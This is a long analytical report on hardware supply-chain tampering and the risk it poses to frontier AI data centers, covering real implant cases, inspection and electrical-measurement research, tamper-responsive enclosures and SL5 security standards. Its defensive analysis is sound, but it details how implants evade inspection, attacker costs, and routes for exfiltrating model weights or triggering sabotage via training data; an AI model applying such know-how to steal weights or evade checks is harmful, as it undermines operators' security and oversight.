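In Israel's pager operation, shell companies, one of them in Hungary, led the Taiwanese brand owner Gold Apollo to work unknowingly with the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, according to a Mossad agent's account in Fortune (2024). Schneier on Security's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* quotes a Washington Post report that the sales pitch came from a former Gold Apollo representative whom Hezbollah trusted.

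Reuters' *How Israel’s bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024) gives the most detail about the battery, based on photographs and a Lebanese source. A 6-gram sheet of plastic explosive lay between two battery cells, next to a strip of flammable material that served as a detonator. Neither the explosive nor the strip contained metal. When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, and no alarm went off. The agents had also set up web pages and online stores for the battery, which didn't otherwise exist on the market, in case a buyer looked it up.

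The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of each pager's battery pack, so the pack stored less energy than a 35-gram pack should. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries ran down faster than expected, but it was still handing out pagers a few hours before they exploded on September 17, 2024. That attack and one with walkie-talkies the next day killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. In November 2024 a spokesman for Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu confirmed that Netanyahu had approved the pager operation.

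Component attestation can't detect a tampered battery, because a battery has no cryptographic key and its contents don't affect any firmware hash. The operation also shows that inspection can fail, since Hezbollah had a suspicious measurement and explained it away.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had put tiny chips on Supermicro server boards during manufacture, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. It cited 17 anonymous sources. The chips supposedly connected to the BMC and altered parts of the operating system on their way to the processor. In a follow-up, Bloomberg reported that a US telecommunications company had found an implant in a Supermicro server's Ethernet connector.

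Apple replied that there was "no truth" to the claim about its servers. Amazon said the report had too many inaccuracies to count. Supermicro said no customer had told it of malicious chips and that an outside audit had found none. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they saw no reason to doubt the companies. Two people whom Bloomberg had quoted by name also said they were skeptical. Krebs on Security (2018) noted the day after publication that nobody had corroborated the story.

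Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another report in 2021. According to the excerpt in Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials described years of federal scrutiny of Supermicro products, including an FBI investigation that began around 2012 and in which the FBI monitored some Supermicro workers' communications. Supermicro rejected this report too. Such an investigation would show that the FBI was suspicious, but not that anyone had put a chip on a board.

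Eight years after Bloomberg's first report, nobody has published a specimen. A secret operation against one ministry might leave none in public, but Bloomberg described boards in the hands of many private companies, any of which could have had one examined. The report's technical plausibility doesn't make up for the lack of a specimen. Hudson built an implant with similar abilities but said openly that nobody outside knew how much of the story was true. In *The Big Hack*, published a year after the first report, Securing Hardware still expected some truth behind the story but was more confident than before that its parts didn't fit together. The specific claim about added chips remains unproven and is probably wrong.

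If such chips existed and changed code after the server had measured it, attestation would have missed them.

### Inverters, trackers and the H20

In May 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found communication devices, including cellular radios, that did not appear in the documentation of some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. Inverters connect solar panels to the power grid, and a hidden radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters cited two unnamed people, who didn't identify the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had examined. A published teardown would have settled whether the radios were there but not why, since an undocumented radio can also be left over from another version of the product.

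In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch buyers who were diverting export-restricted chips to China. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and contained NVIDIA and AMD chips. Most trackers were in the packaging, but in one 2024 case some were reportedly inside the servers as well. If the report is right, a state has already put unlisted hardware into AI servers in transit. A tracker with its own battery needs no connection to the server's circuits, so the GPUs would have passed attestation.

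Two weeks before that report, China's internet regulator had summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US proposals for tracking chips and experts who said that tracking and remote shutdown were technically mature. It published no specimen, code or measurement. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and NVIDIA wanted to sell the H20. Attestation can't settle a dispute like this, because it relies on trusting NVIDIA's signature, and NVIDIA is the company under suspicion.

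A case from August 2026 has much better technical evidence but no clear motive. *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) describes a router bought on Amazon whose firmware contained code that tried to contact an abandoned internet domain. After Baines took over the domain, hundreds of routers began reporting to it. Almost all of them were in China, which makes foreign espionage a less obvious explanation. If the code was in the maker's official firmware, the firmware's hash would match the maker's reference value.

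### Implants in genuine cryptocurrency wallets

The clearest recent example of an implant that attestation misses comes from a theft. Ledger, a French company, sells small devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency accounts. In October 2026, thieves emptied about 315 accounts belonging to people who had bought Ledger devices from CryptoBilis, an authorized seller in Southeast Asia. Zetter (2026), in *Who Is Planting Backdoors in Ledger Crypto Wallets?*, puts the loss at around $102 million.

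Ledger confirmed that one affected device contained an implant. Mark Karpelès, who once ran the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox, bought another and posted pictures of a circuit board hidden under the screen. Karpelès said the implant reads the recovery phrase as the screen displays it and sends it over a mobile network (Zorz, 2026, *Hidden implant in Ledger hardware wallets linked to $93M theft*). Anyone with that phrase can empty the account without the device.

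Karpelès also said the device arrived in intact shrink wrap and passed Ledger's Genuine Check. In this check, the device's security chip proves its identity to Ledger's servers with a factory-installed key, as a network card does in component attestation. The chip was genuine, so it could prove its identity. Ledger acknowledges that the check can't detect added implants if the original chip is intact.

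The hardware researcher Joe Grand had found earlier versions in several devices and told Ledger in March 2026. Slides from his company, Grand Idea Studio, show that the attackers had fitted a smaller battery to make room and altered the charge circuit so that the battery always appeared full. Mossad's engineers also used space meant for the battery, but they did not hide the reduced capacity, so Hezbollah could notice it.

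Nobody has identified the attackers. The motive suggests they were criminals, although some states also steal cryptocurrency. A wallet is far simpler than an AI server, but the attackers got implants into enough products from an authorized seller to rob hundreds of accounts. A buyer in Germany told Zetter they had found implants in two more wallets, both from stores of a large electronics chain. The buyer had owned one of them since August and opened it only after news of the theft.

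### Rare, or rarely found

Hudson suggested to The Intercept that few firmware attacks and hardware implants are known either because the industry is bad at detecting them or because attackers use them only in "very tailored access operations".

There is good evidence that states usually have easier options than tampering with hardware. The Hacker News' *China-Linked Fire Ant Hijacks Cisco Routers to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes a group that captured traffic and suppressed security logs by taking over routers already in use. In the same month, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from several major makers, and 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet. d'Antoine's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* recommends checking a supplier's ordinary security first, because an attacker doesn't need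 a backdoor if that security is poor.

Hardly any of the well-documented cases came to light because a victim inspected the equipment. Leaks exposed the NSA's tampering with shipments and the Crypto AG operation, the tampering with the pagers was discovered when they exploded, and most Ledger owners opened their devices only after the theft. Grand's discovery is the main exception. When a spy only copies data, the victim has no obvious loss or damage to prompt an inspection. A secret US intelligence estimate from 2009 admitted that there was little information on supply-chain operations, largely because "we do not have the access or technology in place" to detect them reliably. It added that victims and investigators were unwilling to report incidents.

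Inspecting hardware thoroughly also takes so much work that few companies would do it without a specific reason to suspect tampering. In one assessment that d'Antoine describes, each motherboard had about 76 parts that inspectors presumed to be active, and the team took about 950 X-ray images per board. Inspectors with 10 to 15 years of experience analyzed each image twice.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Hardware tampering is almost certainly much rarer than hacking, but the public count is too low by an unknown amount. A low overall rate also doesn't mean the risk is low for an especially well-defended target. The NSA used supply-chain operations to reach "isolated or complex networks", where ordinary hacking was hard, and a state would have the same reason to use them against an isolated AI cluster.

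Random teardowns of equipment from likely targets would help to tell the explanations apart if inspectors also published negative results. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 of the 12,500 servers in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Inspectors who recognize every implant would have to take apart about 26 percent of the servers for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognize only half the implants, they would have to take apart about 52 percent. Someone would therefore have to measure the recognition rate first, for example by secretly planting known implants among the samples. If inspectors found most of the planted implants and no others across many valuable targets, that would be evidence that such attacks are rare.

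## Tests of physical inspection and electrical measurement

The number of implants that random teardowns would find depends on how reliably inspectors recognize them. Researchers have measured that reliability mostly on boards far simpler than a server's. Their methods examine the hardware directly instead of relying on a signed response, so in principle they can find parts that have no signing key.

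### What each instrument detects

| Method | What an implant changes | How the instrument detects it | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optical imaging | The parts and markings on the surface | Software compares photographs with a reference | Anything under a shield, inside a part or between board layers |
| X-ray imaging | Metal and silicon inside the board or its parts | Shadows from one angle, or a 3D image computed from many angles | Small changes in a crowded image |
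| Power-network impedance | The electrical properties of the power wiring | Test signals at many frequencies | Parts that take no power from the board |
| Reflections on a signal wire | The wire's impedance at one point | Part of a test signal bounces back from that point | Anything on other wires |
| Electromagnetic emissions | The currents that switch on and off | A probe near the running board | Implants that stay idle during the test |
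| Power use | The current the board draws | A sensor on the supply line | Implants that stay idle during the test |

Optical inspection is cheap enough to use on every board. *FPIC* (2022), which presents a set of labeled board photographs for training inspection software, describes automated optical inspection as central to affordable assurance. But a camera would have missed Elkins's chip if Elkins had put it under the metal shield, and a finished version of Hudson's implant would look like the resistor it replaced. X-rays can reveal what is inside both hiding places, but X-ray inspection takes much longer. Most software for X-ray images extracts a board's wiring, according to Harrison and colleagues, so a person usually still has to decide whether a part belongs.

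Much of the recent research concerns the impedance of a board's power network. This network links the voltage regulators, copper layers, capacitors and chips, and an implant that draws power from the board becomes part of it. According to *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023), each part affects the network's impedance at particular frequencies. A simple network with inductance *L* and capacitance *C* resonates at

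*f* = 1 / (2π√(*LC*))

An implant that added 1 percent to the capacitance would therefore lower the resonance by about 0.5 percent. To look for such shifts, an inspector connects a vector network analyzer, which sends sine waves into the board at one frequency after another and records the reflected signal. If *S* is the ratio of the reflected wave to the one sent, and *Z*₀ is the impedance of the analyzer's cable, the board's impedance is

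*Z* = *Z*₀(1 + *S*) / (1 − *S*)

Reflections can also reveal a tap on a single signal wire. If the tap lowers the wire's impedance from 50 to 45 ohms at one point, about 5 percent of the test signal's voltage bounces back, and the delay shows where the tap is.

### Boards with known implants

In *PDNPulse*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) measured the power networks of seven kinds of board. For one test they built ten Arduino Due boards, small hobbyist computers with just over 50 parts. They added three circuits to five of them: a transistor that leaked data through an indicator light, a microcontroller that could erase the flash memory, and a pair of logic chips that could crash the system. Measurements with probes at three or more well-chosen points separated every tampered board from every genuine one. Accuracy with a single probe ranged from 62 to 91 percent, depending on its position.

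They also detected the kind of microcontroller that Elkins used, on a simple board they designed themselves. In a test more relevant to servers, they bought three genuine Intel network cards and three counterfeits and could tell them apart even through the slot of a switched-off motherboard. An operator could perhaps check cards this way without removing them.

The most complex boards were seven PC motherboards with six layers and hundreds of parts. Zhu and colleagues added nothing to these boards, but found that they came from two production lines. They labeled one line genuine and the other counterfeit, and separated the two groups perfectly. The only difference they could find was one transistor. This sensitivity is impressive, but all seven boards were legitimate products, so the same result in a data center would have been a false alarm.

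The perfect scores also come from tests of very few boards. If a test raises no false alarms on five genuine boards, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

An attacker who expects the test can make the implant harder to detect. In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues placed the microcontroller next to capacitors that steady the power supply. Measuring at any single point away from the implant then did little better than guessing. Measuring between two points on either side of the implant worked better, but accuracy fell when the points were farther apart or the board had more capacitors. They acknowledge that high-performance boards are harder to check because they need many capacitors. AI servers presumably use such boards.

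The simplest retroreflectors and Hudson's data-powered design would not connect to the power network. Zhu and colleagues consider implants powered by data signals plausible but knew of no reported attack that used one. A reflection test on the data wire would be a better way to look for Hudson's implant, if the inspector knew which wire to test.

### What to compare a board with

Nearly all of these methods need a golden sample, a unit known to be untampered whose measurements serve as the reference. Buyers often can't get one, and the easiest substitute is to measure each board on delivery and watch for later changes. As with attestation values recorded on delivery, this can't reveal an implant added at the factory, because the implant was already present when the first measurement was taken.

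*5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell and colleagues, 2022), a report for NIST, describes a better arrangement for deliveries, in which the maker measures each unit before shipping and uploads the result, and the buyer repeats the measurement. The table shows which tampering each kind of reference could reveal with a sufficiently sensitive instrument.

| Reference | Every board altered at the factory | A few boards altered at the factory | Altered in transit | Altered after delivery |
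| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same board on delivery | No | No | No | Yes |
| The same board before shipping | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Other boards of the same model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A simulation from the design files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A simulation is the only one of these references that doesn't depend on a physical board, but it fails if someone has altered the design files. In *Parasitic Circus*, Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) tested this approach on a board they had designed. They simulated the board's reflections with zero, two, three, five, seven and nine capacitors, measured the real board in the same six states, and scored how far each measurement was from each simulation. In most cases, the distance was far smaller when the number of capacitors matched. For example, the measurement with five capacitors had a distance of 21 from the five-capacitor simulation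 and 1,211 from the nine-capacitor simulation.

With seven capacitors, the real board matched the simulation with five better than the correct simulation, scoring 60 against the former and 170 against the latter. An inspector expecting five capacitors could still have caught the two extra ones by setting the limit between 21 and 60. The same limit would have rejected a genuine board with seven, so each design needs its own limit. The inspector needs genuine boards to set it.

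The test was also much easier than finding an implant in a server. The finished board would have 242 components, but Safa and colleagues tested it with at most nine. The capacitors stood in for implants, and even the smallest had about 110 times the capacitance that Zhu and colleagues give for Elkins's type of microcontroller. Even with no parts fitted, the measured resonance differed from the simulated one by 17.2 megahertz because of impurities in the board material. To use this method, an AI developer would need design files from the server maker and approximate electrical values for every part.

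### Listening to a running device

Power use can reveal changes in what a chip is doing and in what is attached to it. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) describes the basic test, which compares a board's power profile with that of a golden sample.

In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of a small microcontroller while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on 1,600 power recordings of the original firmware, then tested it on recordings of firmware they had altered.

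| Change to the firmware | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All four changes together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra calculation for certain inputs | 100% | 100% |
| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in each output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that nobody used | 0% | 0% |

The last row is the most important for spying implants, many of which do nothing until an attacker contacts them. Thummala and colleagues included it to show that the method covers only code that runs during the test. The network scored practically all the recordings with the hidden command as more normal than the untampered ones. The researchers call this result chance-level, but by chance the network would have flagged about 1 in 100 recordings at the stricter setting. The discrepancy suggests that the scores can shift between recording runs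 for reasons unrelated to malicious activity.

All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the percentages are shares of recordings, not of devices. The experiment doesn't measure how much genuine chips differ from one another. It also tested only firmware changes, which attestation would catch on a chip that supports it.

Electromagnetic emissions carry similar information, and an inspector can record them without touching the board. But Thummala and colleagues warn that the results depend on the probe's exact position and on interference, which makes them harder to repeat outside a laboratory.

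### A blind test and a critique

Booth and colleagues describe a blind test in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory evaluated five inspection systems that companies were preparing to sell. The laboratory made an encryption chip in six versions, an original and five variants that the systems should have been able to detect by design. None of the systems distinguished the variants at a statistically significant level. The laboratory concluded that the instruments were maturing faster than their calibration and analysis software.

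The systems examined chips, and a part added to a board can be a much larger change than one made inside a chip. The test also predates the recent work on impedance. It is still a good reason to distrust perfect scores from researchers who chose both the implants and the detection thresholds.

Harrison and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole field. Researchers usually report which test cases their method detected, but most choose their own cases, so nobody can compare the methods or estimate how they would perform against a real attack. Few papers measure how much a realistic implant disturbs a board, and hardly anyone has studied how subtle an attacker could make one. Harrison and colleagues also knew of no comprehensive study of how much genuine boards vary with manufacturing and environment, which an inspector would need to know to tell whether a small deviation is suspicious.

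Zhu and colleagues found that some genuine boards of one model, whose main chips came from different production weeks, differed more from each other than from a board with a recycled chip. They suggest measuring several batches and comparing each board with the most similar batch. This reduces false alarms, but the buyer needs trusted samples from every batch.

Booth and colleagues propose standard test articles, sets of modified and unmodified circuits that different laboratories could use to test their instruments. Participants in a NIST workshop said no such sets existed, although Booth and colleagues later found a few research examples.

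### Inspecting a sample

Suppose inspectors take a random fraction *f* of a cluster's boards and recognize every implant they see. Each tampered board then has a chance of 1 − *f* of escaping. If there are *k* tampered boards, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the inspectors recognize only half the implants, *f* is effectively half as large.

| Tampered boards | 1% inspected | 1% inspected, half of implants recognized | 10% inspected |
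| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | Over 99.9% |

Sampling is a reasonable defense against an attacker who alters boards in bulk, but a poor one against an attacker who needs only one. A thief of model weights may need only one, because a single server can hold a complete copy of a model. Even a 1 percent sample of 100,000 boards would take about 950,000 X-ray images at the rate in the assessment that d'Antoine describes.

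Electrical tests are fast enough to consider for every board, but testing that many boards makes false alarms a problem. Thummala and colleagues consider a false-alarm rate of 1 to 5 percent acceptable, which would mean 1,000 to 5,000 false alarms among 100,000 genuine boards. If ten more boards contained implants, a test that detects 93 percent of tampered boards with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag about nine of them and 1,000 genuine boards, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

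X-raying the 1,009 flagged boards would still be much better than random sampling, because they would include nine of the ten tampered boards. Inspectors who X-ray 1,000 boards at random have only a one-in-ten chance of including any. But this assumes that a detection rate from one microcontroller carries over to server boards, and nobody has shown that it does. A new supplier for one transistor could also make a whole delivery fail, causing many false alarms at once.

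An operator that could investigate only ten alarms would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. A researcher would have to test about 30,000 genuine boards without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence. The largest test by Zhu and colleagues used 39 boards.

### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Inspection before installation cannot detect an implant added later. An alternative is to seal the hardware in an enclosure that monitors itself continuously. *Security system for detecting tampering and thermal side channel attacks* describes one with three layers of conductive mesh, separated by insulation. A circuit sends radio pulses through the mesh and analyzes the response. Drilling through the mesh breaks a trace or connects two neighboring ones, which changes the response. The circuit then alerts the security processor, which erases its working memory, including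 any encryption keys, and stops.

IBM has used active enclosures around security modules, but an AI server is harder to enclose. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider enclosures for AI accelerators as part of a proposal for hardware that would let developers prove how they use their chips. One version would only preserve evidence of tampering, while the other would respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator. They want the enclosure to work with both air and liquid cooling and to add little thermal resistance. Pipes, power lines and network cables also have to pass through it, and each opening gives an attacker a possible way in.

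Servicing may be the bigger obstacle, because parts in a large cluster fail every day. If a technician has to open an enclosure for each repair, the operator has to trust whoever reseals it. Technicians could instead replace whole sealed units, but the operator would then have to trust whoever sealed those. Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing regular maintenance or designing systems that keep running when some hardware fails.

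False alarms also do more damage when the response is automatic. If each of 100,000 enclosures triggered by mistake once a century, the cluster would permanently lose about 1,000 accelerators a year. If the enclosures erased only the keys, the operator could inspect each machine and put it back into service. Petrie and Aarne list even the simpler, evidence-preserving enclosure as future work.

Sensors inside the chip could avoid the cooling problem. In *ImpedanceVerif*, Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2022) measured impedance with an on-chip circuit and could detect a contactless probe near the package or slight polishing of its surface. *ChipletQuake* (2025) extends the idea to neighboring dies in the same package and the wiring layer that connects them. A chip could include such a sensor's reading in its signed attestation report, giving the verifier some information about the surrounding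 hardware. However, the chipmaker would have to build in the sensor, and using the chip's own first reading as the reference would again miss tampering that happened before it.

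## The remaining risk to frontier AI clusters

Nobody has measured how likely a state is to tamper with the hardware of a frontier AI cluster, or how likely it would be to succeed. The available estimates are expert judgments, which several organizations have used to write security standards and designs for such clusters. Many of these standards and designs refer to Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND. A system at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

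### The attacker and its aims

The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al., March 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation, and can use a state's infrastructure and the access its agencies have built up over decades.

Such an attacker could easily afford the parts. At the NSA's 2008 catalog price, buying one FIREWALK implant for each of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster would cost about $134 million. Getting the implants into the servers unnoticed would be much harder.

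An attacker might want to steal model weights, corrupt the model's training or results, or disable the cluster. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect against all three, mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research. A rival state could want that developer's models for itself or simply want to stop the developer from having them.

### Getting a terabyte out

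Model weights are easier to defend than most secrets because they are large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation. A thief has to send the weights somewhere, and sending *S* bytes at *r* bits per second takes 8*S*/*r* seconds.

| Outgoing rate | 1 terabyte of weights | 100 megabytes of source code | 256-bit key |
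| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.8 seconds | 0.26 microseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 13 minutes | 0.26 milliseconds |
| 10 kbit/s | 25 years | 22 hours | 26 milliseconds |

An operator can therefore make theft very slow by limiting how fast data can leave, preferably with hardware that software can't override. For Security Level 4 (SL4), RAND suggests capping total output across all network connections at about 5 percent of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take 20 years. For an isolated network at SL5, it allows at most 50 gigabytes of data to leave each month in any form, including on disks and paper.

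The monthly limit protects a large model much better than a small one. At 50 gigabytes a month, stealing 10 terabytes would take almost 17 years, but stealing 1 terabyte would take only 20 months. A thief could also round each 16-bit weight to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the time for 1 terabyte to five months. Thiergart and colleagues let each developer set the limit and list the right value as an open question. They also note that a limit works only if the model is much larger than the legitimate output that has to leave.

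The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate work.

A cap slows only the traffic that passes through it. IAPS warns that weights could also leave through the management network or a covert channel, so the operator has to limit every connection. An implant with its own mobile radio, like the one in the Ledger wallets, would bypass the cap. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting servers that process the most sensitive models in shielded racks that weaken radio signals at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

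An attacker could also get weights out of the building in a failed part. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so an implant with access to unencrypted weights could store them until a technician returns the part for repair. Destroying failed parts on site would prevent this.

### Keys and sabotage

A 256-bit key takes only 26 milliseconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, so no practical bandwidth cap would stop an attacker from sending one out. The key is useful only to someone who also has the data it protects, but the SL5 draft requires encrypted disks for any transfer between sites that is too large for the capped connections. Someone who had copied such a disk in transit would need only the key, which a memory interposer might recover, as in TEE.fail. A stolen identity key is less useful in an isolated cluster, because a machine impersonating a real one has to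 connect to the isolated network before it can request any weights.

Research secrets are small too, and 100 megabytes of code could leak in a day at the lowest rate in the table. Thiergart and colleagues' list of assets to protect includes research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. RAND's later, separate security framework for these algorithmic insights covers 44 ways to attack them.

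A hardware Trojan can sabotage a cluster without sending any data out. It can act after a set time or wait for a trigger in incoming data. Such data can reach even an air-gapped cluster, one with no connection to outside networks, because developers bring in training data from elsewhere. A circuit like King and colleagues' packet-reading Trojan could presumably recognize a sequence of bytes in a web page collected for training. The SL5 draft requires developers to screen incoming data for content meant to manipulate AI models, but that screening isn't designed to catch a harmless-looking string that only a chip responds to.

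Errors caused by tampering could be mistaken for ordinary faults. Guo and Tomlinson write that many defective chips escape factory tests, and that Google looks for wrong results with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. These measures would probably also catch crude sabotage. They would be less likely to catch a circuit that makes errors only in particular calculations and works correctly during screening tests.

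Guo and Tomlinson recommend keeping training runs going with systems that repeat only the part of a training step that a failed machine lost. This works well when machines fail one at a time, but it doesn't help if the same altered part fails in thousands of servers at once. Spares of the same model may also contain the alteration.

Replacement parts could also be slow to arrive. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* warns that China would probably delay the components needed to repair a sabotaged data center. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that the US government might keep a strategic reserve of critical AI components. Such a reserve would be most useful if it held parts from several makers.

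### What the standards and plans require

The newest SL5 design is RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which covers facilities that run models but don't train them. The table compares it with the earlier RAND report, the SL5 draft, Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST, and the IAPS report.

| Document | What it asks for against hardware tampering | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
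| RAND, 2024 | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source, formal verification of key components, rigorous inspections | A test of whether a supplier is reliable enough |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | Attestation, tamper protection and sample tests for AI accelerators, inspection of critical hardware | Most supply-chain detail, which comes from general NIST guidance |
| Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026 | Hardware roots of trust | The supply chain, the building and the staff |
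| RAND, August 2026 | Minimal, purpose-built parts, formal methods, restricted physical access | Training, and any mention of tampered hardware in RAND's summary |
| IAPS | Research funding, a new standard, moving component supply out of China | Technical requirements |

RAND's 2024 requirements are the strictest and probably the hardest to meet. RAND says operators should have all hardware audited and validated as early as Level 4, and identifies network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. No AI developer could easily make all its own hardware. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, but it can't show that the foundry built that design.

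Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. They respond mostly by asking chipmakers to use anti-tamper techniques at each stage. The developer tests a sample of accelerators to check that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip with a Trojan would pass all three tests unless one of them happened to trigger the Trojan.

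The draft also calls for developers to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, but it sets no minimum for how many parts to inspect or how reliably inspectors must recognize an implant. It describes keys burned into fuses at the factory as an accelerator's "unforgeable identity", although the factory can keep copies of the keys it burns in. This first version concentrates on measures with long lead times, so later versions may fill some of these gaps.

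Guo and Tomlinson call the hardware supply chain "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured" and say states try to install backdoors in servers, accelerators and network equipment, but they leave supply chain security to a separate initiative. This weakens their advice. They describe hardware roots of trust as inherently trusted and effective against hardware and firmware attacks, yet an operator who followed only their draft would be relying on chips from the supply chain they call poorly secured.

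In a 2024 report, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Nevo, who had worked on that report, wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. RAND now says its inference facilities can be built with proven technology. The two positions are compatible because the new design excludes training, keeps the software fixed, and limits both connections and physical access. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends it only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

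The design should also make tampering harder, though that isn't its stated purpose. It has fewer parts where an implant could be hidden, and its restricted access gives attackers fewer chances to add one during repairs. Its data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, can stop theft over links that only bring data in, but a model's answers still have to leave by some route.

IAPS gives tampering more attention than Guo and Tomlinson do. It names hardware supply-chain attacks as one of three neglected threats and mentions cables, cooling and power systems, most of which attestation can't check. Buying fewer parts from China would make tampering harder for the Chinese government, but it wouldn't stop anyone from intercepting a shipment, and IAPS warns that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too.

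Most operators start from older security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most widely used of these were not written for AI training.

### What remains for each kind of tampering

| Tampering | What attestation sees | Best other defense | What remains | Attacker's cost and reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implant on a board | Usually nothing | Encrypted links, locked debug ports and consoles, inspection | Sabotage, and implants that inspectors miss | A few dollars to about $11,000 each, one server at a time |
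| Interposer on the memory bus | Nothing | Memory encryption that varies with every write and rejects old data | Current server processors have neither | Under $1,000, one server, though a stolen key reaches further |
| Hardware Trojan | A genuine chip | Comparing sample chips with their layout, cross-checking results | Trojans in the design itself, and theft by a chip that calculates correctly | Access to a designer, supplier or foundry, up to every chip of one model |
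| Stolen identity key | A genuine chip | The operator's own device list | A copy that takes the place of a listed chip | About €11,000 of equipment for one chip, a whole factory's output if the thief gets its signing key |
| Altered firmware in an unmeasured part | Nothing | Signature checks on updates, encrypted links | Sabotage through power and reset lines | Low for someone who controls the BMCs, possibly thousands of servers |
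| Retroreflector | Nothing | Encryption, shielding | Unencrypted cables outside a shield | About $5,000 of equipment, one cable within a few meters |
| Part altered during repair | A genuine replacement | Guarded spares from the original delivery, escorts | Implants already inside the spares | An insider or an intercepted package, one server per repair |

The costs come from published experiments and the NSA's catalog. They leave out salaries, bribes and the work of gaining access, which would make up most of the cost of a real operation.

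For theft, a Trojan in the accelerator is probably the hardest problem in the table, because encryption can't hide the weights from it. For sabotage, tampering with unmeasured parts in bulk is a bigger concern than tampering with individual ones, because one altered firmware file for a power supply or programmable logic chip could disable many servers at once.

### Hardware or an easier way in

A state may be unlikely to attack through hardware because other routes are cheaper and faster. Nevo writes that software flaws account for a major portion of data intrusions and that people are among the most common ways in. The experts RAND consulted in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An insider with access to the weights may be able to copy them without touching any hardware, and an attacker can exploit a newly discovered software flaw the same day, whereas a hardware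 Trojan takes years.

Only one of the 38 attack methods RAND lists covers equipment tampered with before delivery, and that one also covers operating systems and chat software. Most of RAND's examples of it involve flawed software or stolen credentials.

However, every SL5 plan tries to close the easier routes. Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the cluster from outside networks, let only tested and signed code near the weights, and let nobody be alone with the machines. If these measures work, hardware tampering becomes relatively more attractive. A state that already has a suitable implant can also reuse it for much less than it cost to develop. The small number of reported cases is little reassurance, because many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

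Attackers can also combine these routes. A technician recruited by a state could install an interposer in minutes, and the key it recovers could decrypt data that hackers copied earlier.

Attackers are almost certainly more likely to steal weights from an internet-connected cluster through software flaws or insiders than through tampered hardware. Tampered hardware is a serious possibility for an isolated cluster near SL5, probably with an insider's help. Tampering is even more plausible for sabotage, because the attacker can prepare years before a conflict and doesn't have to get any data out.

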